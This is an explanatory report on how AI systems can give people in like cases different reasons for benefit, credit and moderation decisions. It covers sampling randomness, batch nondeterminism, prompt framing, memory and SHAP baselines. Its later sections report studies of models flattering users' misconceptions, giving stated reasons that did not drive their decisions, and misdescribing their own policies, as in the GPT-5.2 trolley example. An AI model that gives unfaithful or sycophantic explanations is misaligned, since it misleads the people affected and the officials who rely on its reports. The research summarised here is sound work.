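# Keeping an AI's reasons uniform across users in benefit, credit and content moderation decisions

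## What are uniform reasons, and when may two people be given different explanations?

Public agencies, lenders and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit or a loan and which posts to remove. Increasingly, they also use it to explain those decisions to the people affected. Reasons are uniform when like cases get the same grounds, in the same order of importance and with the same route of appeal, whatever the wording. When a system writes a new explanation for each case, two people in the same position may get different letters. If only the wording differs, this usually does no harm, but the letters may also rest on different grounds, or one may be true and the other false.

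Officials were expected to give reasons long before AI. Mashaw (2012) describes reason-giving as a common and important feature of administrative law in the European Union and the United States. Lenders also have duties to explain why they refuse credit, and large platforms have duties to explain why they remove content.

### Three settings and three kinds of system

US states are turning to AI to help run safety-net programmes and reduce caseloads, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), and advocates warn that there is little evidence of safeguards. In Michigan, an AI tool reviews Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) cases line by line so that staff can check a determination before the federal food benefit is paid (Route Fifty, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past automation failures*, 2026).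 Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, is testing AI to evaluate requests for prior authorisation, the insurer's consent before treatment. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reports widespread delays and denials of care, based on about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government.

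The number of decisions is also growing. New conditions on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, may require states to check each person's compliance every quarter or more often, making eligibility what CHAI's *AI in Medicaid Enrollment* (2026) calls "a continuous adjudication process". Someone in such a programme can compare their letter with a neighbour's and with the one they received three months before.

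In mortgage lending, a system typically screens the application and proposes approval or denial, a loan officer makes the final decision, and the applicant gets the outcome with an explanation. On a social media platform, software or a human moderator removes a post and the user gets a notice that names the rule. Uniformity is harder to achieve on a platform because a rule against harassment leaves much to judgement, while benefit rules are often numerical.

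Three kinds of system make these decisions. One is a rules engine, software in which programmers have written the eligibility rules as conditions, such as refusing an applicant whose countable savings exceed the limit. The ground for a refusal is whichever condition the applicant fails, so it can be read in the code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* documents four experiments on whether commercial language models can help translate SNAP and Medicaid policy into such code faster. A language model used this way helps build the engine but doesn't have to be involved in individual cases.

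A scoring model turns many features of a case into one number, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default, and a cut-off turns that number into a decision. A rejected applicant has not failed any single condition, so the lender has to work out afterwards which features counted against the applicant. One common technique, Shapley additive explanations (SHAP), gives each feature a weight for its contribution to the prediction. This explanation is post hoc, meaning that a separate process produces it after the decision. Lenders can then translate the weights into reason codes, which are grounds chosen from a fixed list and recorded with the decision.

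A language model can make the decision itself, or it can only write the notice for a decision that a rules engine, a score or an official has already made. In practice, these roles can be hard to separate. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency under which a model on Google's cloud service reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommends that the agency approve, deny or modify the claim, and supplies its own analysis. A human referee then reviews the draft and signs or revises it. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee formally decides, but can do little more than skim in five minutes, and Pasquale asks whether the model will "simply provide plausible rationales" for overworked staff to rubber-stamp. If that happens, the model has chosen both the outcome and the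 reasons for it.

### Decision, ground and wording

A notice combines a decision, a ground and a wording. The decision is the outcome for the person, such as refusal, approval or removal. The ground is a fact about the case together with the rule that makes the fact count towards the decision. The wording is the text the agency or company uses to tell the person the ground. Lawyers call the whole notice a statement of reasons.

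Suppose a platform removes a post offering a hunting rifle for sale. The ground for removal is that the post offers a firearm and the platform bans firearm sales. The notice could read "We took down your post because it offers a gun for sale" or "Your listing of 3 May breaks our rule on firearms", and the ground would be the same. But if the platform tells another seller that an identical listing was removed as spam, it has given a different ground for the same decision.

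A separate question is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what drove the decision. A ground can be true of someone without having affected the decision. The rifle seller may also have posted spam that day. A notice citing the spam would then be true, but it would mislead the seller if the software had reacted only to the rifle.

### Two limits and two letters

Suppose a benefit has a monthly income limit of $2,000 and a savings limit of $3,000. Ruth and Omar each earn $2,150 a month and have $3,600 in savings. The agency refuses both. In its letters, it correctly tells Ruth that her income is above the limit and Omar that his savings are above the limit.

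Ruth gives up a shift, which brings her income down to $1,950, and applies again. The agency refuses her because of her savings. Omar spends $700 of his savings on a car repair he had been putting off, which leaves him with $2,900, and the agency refuses him because of his income. An appeal would not have helped either of them. Even if Ruth had proved that $200 of her pay was one-off overtime that the agency should have ignored, she would still have been refused because of her savings.

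The trouble comes from the form of the rule. The agency pays only if income is at or below $2,000 *and* savings are at or below $3,000, so exceeding either limit is enough for a refusal. Ruth exceeds both, and the decision would change only if her income and savings both came within the limits. This defeats a common way of looking for grounds, which is to change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes. The agency would still refuse Ruth if only her income or only her savings were lower, so someone using this method would conclude that neither fact mattered, even though together they fully explain the refusal.

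A rules engine can produce the same defect without anyone intending it. If it checks income first and stops at the first failure, Ruth's letter is faithful, since income triggered the refusal, but it gives her only half of the information she needs. If the agency runs Omar's case through the same engine, he gets the same half. Their reasons are then uniform but incomplete, so the agency should list every ground that would have been enough for refusal by itself, and list the same grounds for both of them.

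People act on the reasons a notice gives them. *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, from Propel, a company that makes an app for SNAP recipients, describes how someone who misses a deposit generally has to identify the reason, usually from the agency's notice, and then take the right action to fix it. This description is hard to dispute, even though Propel has a product to promote. If the notice lists only some of the grounds, the recipient will set out to fix only those.

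### Why the grounds should match

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives one argument for consistency in his article *Giving Reasons* (1995) and again in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason, he explains in the book, is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because the patient has high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol. So whoever gives a reason is presumptively committed to following it in the other cases it covers, though other considerations may outweigh it in a later case. Schauer compares this commitment to a promise because people rely on the reasons they hear, and it is wrong to encourage that reliance and then undercut it.

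An agency that refuses Omar because his savings exceed $3,000 therefore implies that it would refuse others with savings above that amount. If it pays his neighbour, who has $5,000 and is otherwise in the same position, it has to explain the difference or admit that savings were not the real reason. As an example from the courts, Schauer cites Shelley v. Kraemer, a 1948 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce racially restrictive agreements between private owners, reasoning that court enforcement turns private discrimination into an act of the state. The Court was unwilling to apply that reasoning in later disputes over wills, trusts and trespass. Lawyers call a decision "unprincipled" when the court gives a reason that it will not apply to other cases the reason covers.

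Schauer's argument does not strictly show that Ruth and Omar should get the same grounds, because it applies only to an agency that abandons its stated reason in the next case. This agency can keep both commitments, since it refuses everyone over the income limit and everyone over the savings limit. The argument does support a complaint about reliance. "We refuse people over the income limit" does not logically imply "we will pay you once you are under it", but most people who read a refusal letter that gives only one ground will draw that conclusion, and Ruth gave up wages because she drew it.

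The principle that like cases should be treated alike fills the gap, provided someone specifies which likenesses count. Here the benefit rules specify income and savings, on which Ruth and Omar are identical. The agency refused them both but told them different things. What it told them is part of how it treated them, because it determines what each can do next. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi similarly argue that giving adequate reasons is a significant part of respecting a person's agency. On that view, Ruth has a grievance even if she would never have qualified.

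Schauer also points out that a court that gives reasons reduces its own freedom in cases it cannot yet foresee. Courts often avoid this by explaining little or nothing. Trial judges rule on objections with one word, and juries give no reasons at all. A benefits agency under fixed limits loses very little freedom by giving reasons, because the limits already bind it. A platform that meets a new kind of post loses more, and may have good cause to state a narrow ground until it has seen further examples. But it can still give the same narrow ground to every user whose post is of that kind.

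Another objection draws on Sunstein (1995), who argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that well-functioning legal systems often produce agreement on results among people who disagree about fundamental principles. If judges don't have to reconcile their deepest reasons, it can seem excessive to demand that a welfare office or a content moderation team give uniform reasons.

The objection loses much of its force because the officials agree on more than the result. Sunstein (1994), in his lectures on the same theme, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, writes that they also agree on "a narrow or low-level explanation for it". In one of his examples, from benefits law, people can agree that a claimant must show "disability", defined in a rule-bound way, without any theory of which disabled people deserve what. Another example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members could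 not have agreed on a ranking of crimes by desert and had no evidence to rank them by deterrence. They based their guidelines mainly on average past practice, which gave them a rule that all of them could apply. A ground, in the sense used here, is an explanation at this low level. "Your savings are over the limit" is compatible with any view of why there should be a limit. Officials can therefore disagree about the programme's purpose and still send Ruth and Omar the same list.

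Some harder cases remain. Sunstein also describes judges who agree that the abortion ruling Roe v. Wade should stand, some out of respect for precedent, others because they think it protects privacy or women's equality. Those reasons would lead to different results in other disputes. Similarly, two moderators may agree to remove a post, one because it harasses somebody and the other because it publishes a home address. The user needs to know which reason applies, since deleting the address would fix only the second problem. The platform has to decide which grounds it is relying on, and if either would have been enough, it should give both.

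Much of Sunstein's case for tolerating divergence also depends on features of human institutions. Judges with opposed convictions have to live with and respect one another, and they have little time. These pressures don't apply to two sessions of a language model (separate runs, each with its own user, prompt and history), so an agency that lets one session cite income and another cite savings isn't accommodating anybody's conscience. Sunstein's remark that losers lose less when a ruling avoids large theories does still apply, and it supports writing letters that give plain, specific reasons. Omar, for example, is better off hearing about the $3,000 limit than about who deserves public help.

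Sunstein points out that a rule forbidding anyone under twenty to work would be unjust even if everyone agreed on what it meant. Uniform reasons have the same limit, because an agency can send every applicant the same reason even when the rule behind it is bad or the reason is false.

### Different texts for different readers

Uniform reasons don't require identical letters. Propel's *Using AI for SNAP notices* lists reasons why recipients find the notices confusing. One is the amount of legally required text, which can bury the important part so deeply that people stop reading and call the agency. A plainer letter serves these readers better. Someone who reads only Vietnamese needs a translation, a blind applicant may need audio or braille, and a person with a learning disability may need short sentences and pictures. If an agency sent everyone the same text, it would state the same grounds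 to all of them, but some could not find out what those grounds were.

Whoever simplifies an explanation may also leave out some of the grounds for the decision. An easy-read version of Ruth's letter that mentions only income is shorter and friendlier, but it leads her to seek the wrong remedy. Translation can cause the same problem, though the risk is smaller. For instance, the other language's word for "savings" may not cover the second-hand car that the rule counts.

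Lenders have another reason to write separate texts, since a loan officer wants risk ratios and an applicant wants to know what to do next. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) describes LEXMA, a system built to write both. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on US mortgage applications from 2024, about three quarters of which lenders had approved. For each application, the model reasons internally, writes an explanation, and then gives its decision. The researchers trained one adapter (an add-on set of weights) to make correct decisions for both audiences, and a second to improve the tone of the consumer text. The tone training rewarded explanations for reading at or below an eighth-grade level and for using more polite wording, such as "please" and "thank you". The researchers kept the first adapter frozen during this training,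 intending to change the style without changing the decision rule.

Cheng and colleagues warn that just telling a language model to address a different audience can change its decision, and their own comparison supports this. When told to write for an expert, OpenAI's GPT-5 approved 64% of the applications that lenders had approved, compared with 71% when told to write to the applicant.

LEXMA's reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that its expert version approves about 74 applications in 100 and its consumer version about 88. Among the applications that lenders had refused, the expert version approves roughly three in ten and the consumer version roughly six in ten. The researchers nonetheless conclude that tone training does not materially alter the decisions. The two versions have similar F1 scores, 0.897 for the expert version and 0.893 for the consumer version, but F1 combines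 recall and precision, and the differences in these nearly cancel out. Recall, the share of lender-approved applications that the model also approves, is 0.890 for the expert version and 0.967 for the consumer version. Precision, the share of the model's approvals that match the lender's, falls from 0.903 to 0.830.

So for at least 13 applications in every 100, the two versions reach opposite decisions on the same file. A loan officer could be reading a note that recommends denial while the applicant's draft offers congratulations. The tone training seems responsible, because before it the model approved applications at nearly the same rate under both sets of instructions. A likely cause is that the model writes its decision after the explanation, and the decision depends on that explanation. After a warm, encouraging explanation, the model may be more likely to finish with "Approved".

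Online participants preferred the trained model's consumer message to the untrained model's in 78% of 536 comparisons. They also rated it more actionable (4.1 out of 5, up from 3.4) and more trustworthy. But they could not tell whether a message named the factors that had driven the decision, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the expert and consumer texts for one application cited the same reasons. They let the model choose which factors to mention because they thought, reasonably, that no fixed list would suit every loan. The study is good evidence that people value a text written for them, but it does not show that the applicant and the loan officer are given the same reasons.

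### Uniform letters and boilerplate

People who have been refused with the sentence "you do not meet the programme's financial criteria" have reason to be wary of uniformity, because every refused applicant could be sent that sentence without learning which criterion they failed.

But the sentence gives no ground, because a ground includes a fact about the case. "Your savings were $3,600 on 1 March; the limit is $3,000" follows a fixed pattern that the agency can use ten thousand times, yet each recipient still learns a specific fact about their own case that they can dispute. Schauer's argument helps explain why vague letters appeal to those who send them, since a sentence that covers everyone doesn't commit the agency to anything in the next case. Some decisions need very little explanation. Pasquale gives the example of a driver filmed passing a red light, where a simple description is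 enough.

Pasquale's deeper worry about machine-written reasons is that in many cases a human being should work out the rationale in response to the applicant's arguments, and a language model can only simulate doing that. Adding more specific facts to the reasons would not resolve this worry. Pasquale draws on Tickner v Chapman, an Australian case in which a minister had a duty to consider people's representations about a sacred site but read only a summary. The judges held that the minister had to apply his own mind to what people had submitted.

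This argument is mainly about who must think through each claim, and a referee who thinks hard about every one may still give two like claimants different grounds. But it does limit how uniform letters can be. If Ruth has written that $800 of the money in her account belongs to her mother, the agency has to answer that. Omar's letter will contain no such passage because he didn't raise the point, so the two cases now differ in a way that matters. An agency that sent Ruth only the standard two grounds would be consistent, but it would have failed to consider her claim.

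### A test for two notices

When two people's cases are alike under the rules, their notices may be worded differently but must give the same grounds in the same order of importance, rely on the same facts and offer the same route of appeal. A reviewer can check this by reducing each notice to these items and comparing the lists.

| Difference between two notices in like cases | Allowed? | What varies |
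|---|---|---|
| One is in Spanish and gives both grounds with the same figures | Yes | Wording |
| One is an easy-read version that leaves out the savings limit | No | Grounds |
| A loan officer sees a debt-to-income ratio of 47.3%; the applicant reads that debt payments take nearly half of monthly income | Yes | Wording |
| Two borrowers with the same score and the same inputs see "short credit history" and "high debt" in opposite order | No | Order |
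| One counts savings on 1 March and the other on 1 April, though the rule fixes the date | No | Facts relied on |
| One user gets a link to an appeal form and the other a link to the general help pages | No | Route of appeal |

The order of the reasons matters most with a scoring model, because a borrower will sensibly start by fixing whatever lowered their score the most. In Ruth's case neither limit matters more than the other, so the agency can list them in the order of the regulations in every letter.

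Explanations may also differ when one person asks for more detail. If Omar asks how the agency valued his savings account, he should get a longer explanation than Ruth, who did not ask, as long as it does not add a ground for the decision that was missing from his letter.

Most disputes about the test will be about whether two cases are alike. Suppose two users post the same insult. The platform removes both posts but suspends only one account, because that user had two earlier violations and the rules provide for suspension at the third. Both notices should give the same reason for the removal, and the suspended user's notice should also give the reason for the suspension, with the dates of the earlier violations. A difference between the users justifies a different explanation only if the platform can point to a rule that makes it relevant.

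## Why can an AI system give different reasons for the same case?

A language model can give different reasons to two people with identical cases, like Ruth and Omar, or to one person if the agency runs her file twice. None of the causes is related to the benefit rules. A scoring model always gives the same score for the same inputs, but the main reason for that score depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

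### Random sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model has written "We refused your application because your" and gives "income" a probability of 55% and "savings" 40%. In 100 sessions on Ruth's file, the model will give her income as the reason about 55 times and her savings about 40 times. The rest of each letter will usually fit the word picked, because the model uses everything already written to calculate the probabilities for the next token.

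A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At zero, it always takes the most likely token, so every letter in this example would cite income. Ruth and Omar would then get the same reason, but it would be as incomplete as one from a rules engine that stops at the first failure.

Many current models can't be run at a temperature of zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services. Of these fourteen deployments, eight rejected a temperature of zero and four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

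### Variation at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different texts. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

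The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. Ruth's letter can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

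*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model's answers can also change with the number or version of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different line of reasoning.

The Feynman texts first differed only in wording, since Queens is part of New York City, but in legal questions the outcome can change too. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented, and asked three models which side should win, repeating each case 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5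 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently, so an official who saw only one answer would have had no reason to suspect that the next run might favor the other side.

These models date from 2024, and the questions were hard enough that the judges disagreed. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would give inconsistent answers about a fixed savings limit. They are probably a better guide to how often it would do so when applying a rule against harassment, where two moderators could also reasonably disagree.

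Suzuki tested current models on a task closer to an eligibility check. Each model read public documents about blood glucose meters, judged whether they met a requirement, gave a reason and quoted its evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days. Twelve of the fourteen deployments changed their judgement on at least one prompt, and the least stable did so on 18 of the 70 within a single day.

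The evidence that the models cited changed even more often. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its judgement on 11 prompts and its cited passages on 23. One requirement called for at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run the model judged this requirement met and cited studies that had used ten meters. In another it judged the requirement unmet and cited different studies in the same document, which had tested each meter only twice. In the other three runs it said it could not determine whether the requirement was met. Some deployments also cited different passages when they reached the same judgement in all five runs, so an agency that compares only decisions will miss some of the differences in the evidence behind them.

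Suzuki measured the commercial services from outside and could not tell what caused their variation. Most were sampling at random, which could explain it without batching. Reducing the amount of reasoning made judgements change on more prompts in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. Suzuki could isolate batching, however, on a separate server running an open model, Gemma 4 31B. Every output was identical when the server used arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size. Without that arithmetic, and with eight requests running at once, the text changed on 58 of 70 prompts and the judgement on 5. The result calls for some caution because Suzuki works for a company that built the repeatable system in this comparison, but it agrees with the Thinking Machines result.

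These experiments all measure a form of repeat agreement, which is how often two sessions with the same case and user details give the same grounds. Repeat agreement is the baseline for judging every other cause, because a change in the prompt or the user matters only if it lowers agreement below the level that random variation alone would produce.

### How the question is phrased

An agency can fix its own prompt, but caseworkers may add questions in their own words, and applicants describe their circumstances in theirs. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares how consistently a model answers when a request is reworded with how consistently it answers when the same request is repeated. Across 25 models that acted as judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop was large enough to matter in practice. Agreement fell by 0.181 on the task with an ordered rating scale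 and by 0.057 on the next most affected task, so a model that grades how serious a violation is may be more exposed than one that only sorts cases into categories.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on questions of legal interpretation, each worded nine ways, with "covered" or "not covered" as the possible answers. Every model was inconsistent. On 33 items, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave one answer to five of the wordings and the opposite answer to the other four. The researchers warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. An official could do this without bad intent by rephrasing a question whenever the first answer looks odd.

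Leading questions have a more predictable effect. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on law, finance and medicine, varying the question while keeping the facts of each case the same. On multiple-choice items, the models were right 55–62% of the time when the question was neutral, 70–90% when it named the correct option and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. In one example, somebody wants to sue a shop that has closed. A model answered "Yes" both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?"

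When the questions were in yes/no form, no model answered every version of any case correctly. The test was severe, because each case had more than 50 versions and a single mistake meant failing it. The models also had to answer in a few tokens, without reasoning, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may well do better. The direction of the error still matters for casework. A caseworker who asks "Is he over the savings limit?" directs the model to one ground, while asking "Why doesn't he qualify?" leaves both open.

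### What the user seems to want

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. If Omar asks an agency's chatbot "This is about my savings, isn't it?", the easiest reply is yes. A simple yes would be true but would leave out his income. Ruth, who asks about her income, could get a similar reply that leaves out her savings.

A user may also win sympathy without stating any view, though the evidence on this is mixed. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that adding an emotional story to cases governed by rules had no measurable effect on the models' decisions (a change of −0.8%, with a confidence interval from −4.2% to +2.8%). However, *Judge AI* (2026) found a sympathy effect in several newer models asked to act as judges. GPT-4o had shown no such effect, despite many prompts meant to elicit it.

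The two results may be compatible, because a numerical limit leaves little room for sympathy, while a judge often has some discretion. If so, a sad story should have little effect on whether a system finds that Ruth's savings exceed $3,000, but it could affect whether she qualifies for a hardship exception, or which ground a moderator's software gives for removing a post. *Judge AI* also shows that old tests may not hold for a newer model, which can have a bias its predecessor lacked.

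### Memory and personalisation

Many chatbots now store notes about a user and bring them into later sessions, so two people can type the same question about the same case and unknowingly give the model different inputs.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested whether models go along with a user's misconception after the user has expressed it in a generated conversation. Across three memory systems and five models, the models agreed with the mistake more when they used a memory system than when they used the plain chat history. The step that extracts notes from a conversation contributed substantially to the increase. This may be because a note such as "believes the refusal was about his job" keeps the user's belief but drops the discussion that cast doubt on it.

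Other studies found smaller or less regular effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was poor at building profiles. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) covers factual questions in philosophy and law. Personalisation did not significantly change how often eight of nine models agreed with a wrong belief in philosophy, or seven of nine in law. Opinions stated by the user did lower accuracy.

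So stored mistakes seem more dangerous than stored personal details, though the studies used different methods and none tested benefit notices. The problem applies mainly to chat assistants, because an agency that generates each notice from the case file alone gives the model no earlier conversation to draw on.

### Language

A language model receives a Spanish version of a case as a different sequence of tokens from the English one. Translation probably causes at least as much variation as rewording a question in English, but *FramingQA* and *Recalling Too Well* both used only English, so neither shows how large the effect is. A researcher could measure it with the test set in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which includes questions about eligibility for 50 US government benefits. Each prompt contains all the information the model needs, so the correct answer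 should not depend on how the applicant writes. The researcher could translate the questions into Spanish or Vietnamese and compare both the answers and the reasons given. The next section covers differences tied to a person's name or group.

### Silent model updates

A provider can change a model, or the software and hardware that run it, without changing the model's name. Suzuki tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on two days, running every prompt five times each day. All five runs of a prompt gave the same judgement within a day. From the first day to the second, however, the judgement changed on one prompt through one Google service and on two prompts through the other, although the model's identifier stayed the same.

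Only three of 140 comparisons showed a change, and Suzuki could not see what, if anything, had changed at Google. But anyone who had tested the model on only one day would have found its judgements perfectly stable. On Suzuki's own system, where the cause was known, moving to a different type of GPU changed 30 of 650 judgements on identical prompts.

This matters for programmes that check people repeatedly, as Medicaid may do every quarter. A recipient's notice may give a different reason from one review to the next, even if their circumstances, the rules and the name of the model have stayed the same.

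### The comparison group in a scoring model

A credit score can be perfectly repeatable and still have two different main reasons. Suppose a lender's score falls by 0.2 points for each percentage point of credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a borrower is using, and by 5 points for each late payment. An applicant has a utilisation of 60% and 2 late payments. To explain the score, the lender compares the applicant with the average of some group:

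contribution = weight × (applicant's value − group average)

For a score like this one, which adds up weighted features, SHAP gives the same result if it treats the features as independent. The lender could reasonably compare the applicant with everyone who applied or only with those it approved.

| Comparison group | Average utilisation and late payments | Contribution of utilisation | Contribution of late payments | Main reason |
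|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40% and 0.8 | −0.2 × (60 − 40) = −4 | −5 × (2 − 0.8) = −6 | Late payments |
| Approved applicants | 20% and 0.5 | −0.2 × (60 − 20) = −8 | −5 × (2 − 0.5) = −7.5 | Utilisation |

The reasons given for a credit decision can depend on which group the applicant is compared with. A comparison with all applicants explains why this person scored below the average applicant, while a comparison with approved applicants explains why they scored below the average person who got a loan. Both calculations are correct, and the applicant's record, score and decision are the same in both.

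The order changes because approved applicants differ from the whole pool mostly in utilisation. Their average utilisation is 20 percentage points lower, which is worth 4 points of score, while their average number of late payments is only 0.3 lower, which is worth 1.5. Switching to the approved group therefore reduces the lead of late payments over utilisation by 2.5 points, and in this case the lead was only 2. For someone with 3 late payments and the same utilisation, the lead would be 7 points, so late payments would come first whichever group the lender used. The choice of group changes the order only for applicants whose reasons are fairly close in points.

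US credit rules allow several comparison groups, so two lenders with the same model could give this applicant different main reasons. One lender's main reason could also change over time, even if neither the model nor the applicant changes. For example, if the lender recalculates the averages every quarter, and average utilisation among all applicants falls below 30% while average late payments stay at 0.8, utilisation becomes this applicant's main reason.

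Paying down balances until utilisation reaches 20% would add 8 points to this applicant's score, whatever reasons are in the letter. But someone who reads that late payments were the main problem may conclude that they can only wait.

### Does the stated reason drive the decision?

A lender that uses a simple weighted score can calculate exactly how much each factor contributed to a decision. A language model's explanation is more generated text, and it may not describe what produced the decision. One way to test the explanation is to change the factor it names and see whether the decision changes.

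Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons six open models gave for ruling out an answer. The models answered trivia questions, such as which of two films had the director who died later, by choosing among four or six candidates with short profiles. Each model then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what was missing from that profile. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B said it had ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death and asked again, and the model chose that film. When Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original answer.

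Rastogi compared the two sentences across many questions by counting the cases in which only one of them changed the model's choice to the edited candidate. In the first part of the experiment, which used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, only the missing fact did so in 25 cases and only the unrelated sentence in 7. The odds ratio is therefore 25/7, or 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), so the stated reason seems to have had some influence. But these 32 cases came from about 380 questions, so most of the time it made no difference which sentence Rastogi added.

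The other parts did not replicate the result. With three different models, the counts were 10 and 6, an odds ratio of 1.67. With the original models and six candidates instead of four, they were 32 and 15, an odds ratio of 2.13. Both effects were in the same direction as the first result, but neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The three different models produced too few switches to determine whether the effect was weaker in them or missed significance by chance.

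In Rastogi's six-candidate version, the same unrelated sentence also changed the model's choice more often when it was attached to the candidate the model had ruled out than to one it had not mentioned (36 cases against 9). A model that switches after someone supplies the missing fact may therefore be reacting to the edit rather than the fact, so the comparison with an unrelated sentence is essential.

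About 32% of the specific complaints were about missing information that the profile actually contained, a simpler finding that may be more relevant to people who receive notices. The equivalent in a benefits letter would be telling a claimant that no proof of address is on file when the agency has it. The claimant would send the document again, and it would not help.

The rate could be quite different in real casework. Rastogi used small models (3 to 14 billion parameters), and nearly all the test items were about dates of birth or death, parents or film directors. The added sentences also differed from the unrelated ones in ways other than the missing fact, such as how naturally they read. Rastogi concludes that it is "still unknown" whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

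*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports a related test on legal questions. The test kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal authority the model had to apply. For instance, a model might have to decide whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters violated the right to private life, and then whether the same conduct violated the ban on torture. Across seven open models, the reasoning named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. When the authority changed, the verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

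The low end of that range does not prove unfaithful reasoning, since the same facts can violate both rights or neither. The fairest check used contract cases in which the correct answer differed between the two clauses, so a model that applied each clause properly would have changed its verdict every time. The models changed their verdicts in 50.0% to 66.7% of these cases, but there were only twelve per model, and some failures were probably simply legal errors. The authority did have some influence. On one set of human rights cases, swapping it changed 31.0% to 58.6% of verdicts, while merely rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3%.

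The high rate of correct citation is less impressive because the prompt identified the authority at issue. Similarly, an agency could find that every session cites the right regulation only because the regulation is in the prompt. The notices would be consistent, but this would not show that the model had applied the rule they cite.

Models can also misdescribe their general policies. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked Llama-3.1-8B how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It said it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but in a separate session it wrote an argument for ignoring non-western thinkers. The researchers had another model predict refusals from such stated rules. Training the first model to make its rules and behaviour agree raised the success of these predictions from 36% to 92%, so training can remove at least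 some of the mismatch.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on yes/no predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 or is about to leave a job. Each model gave an answer and explained it. Other models then tried to predict what it would answer about a similar person who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

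gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation improves predictions from 70% to 79% correct, it has added 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that a self-explanation contains some information about how the model decides that another model's explanation lacks.

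Random variation explains some of the remaining gap, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that changes between runs, but it doesn't explain most of it. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, while the explanations produced a gain of 35.6%.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning every predictor got the answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

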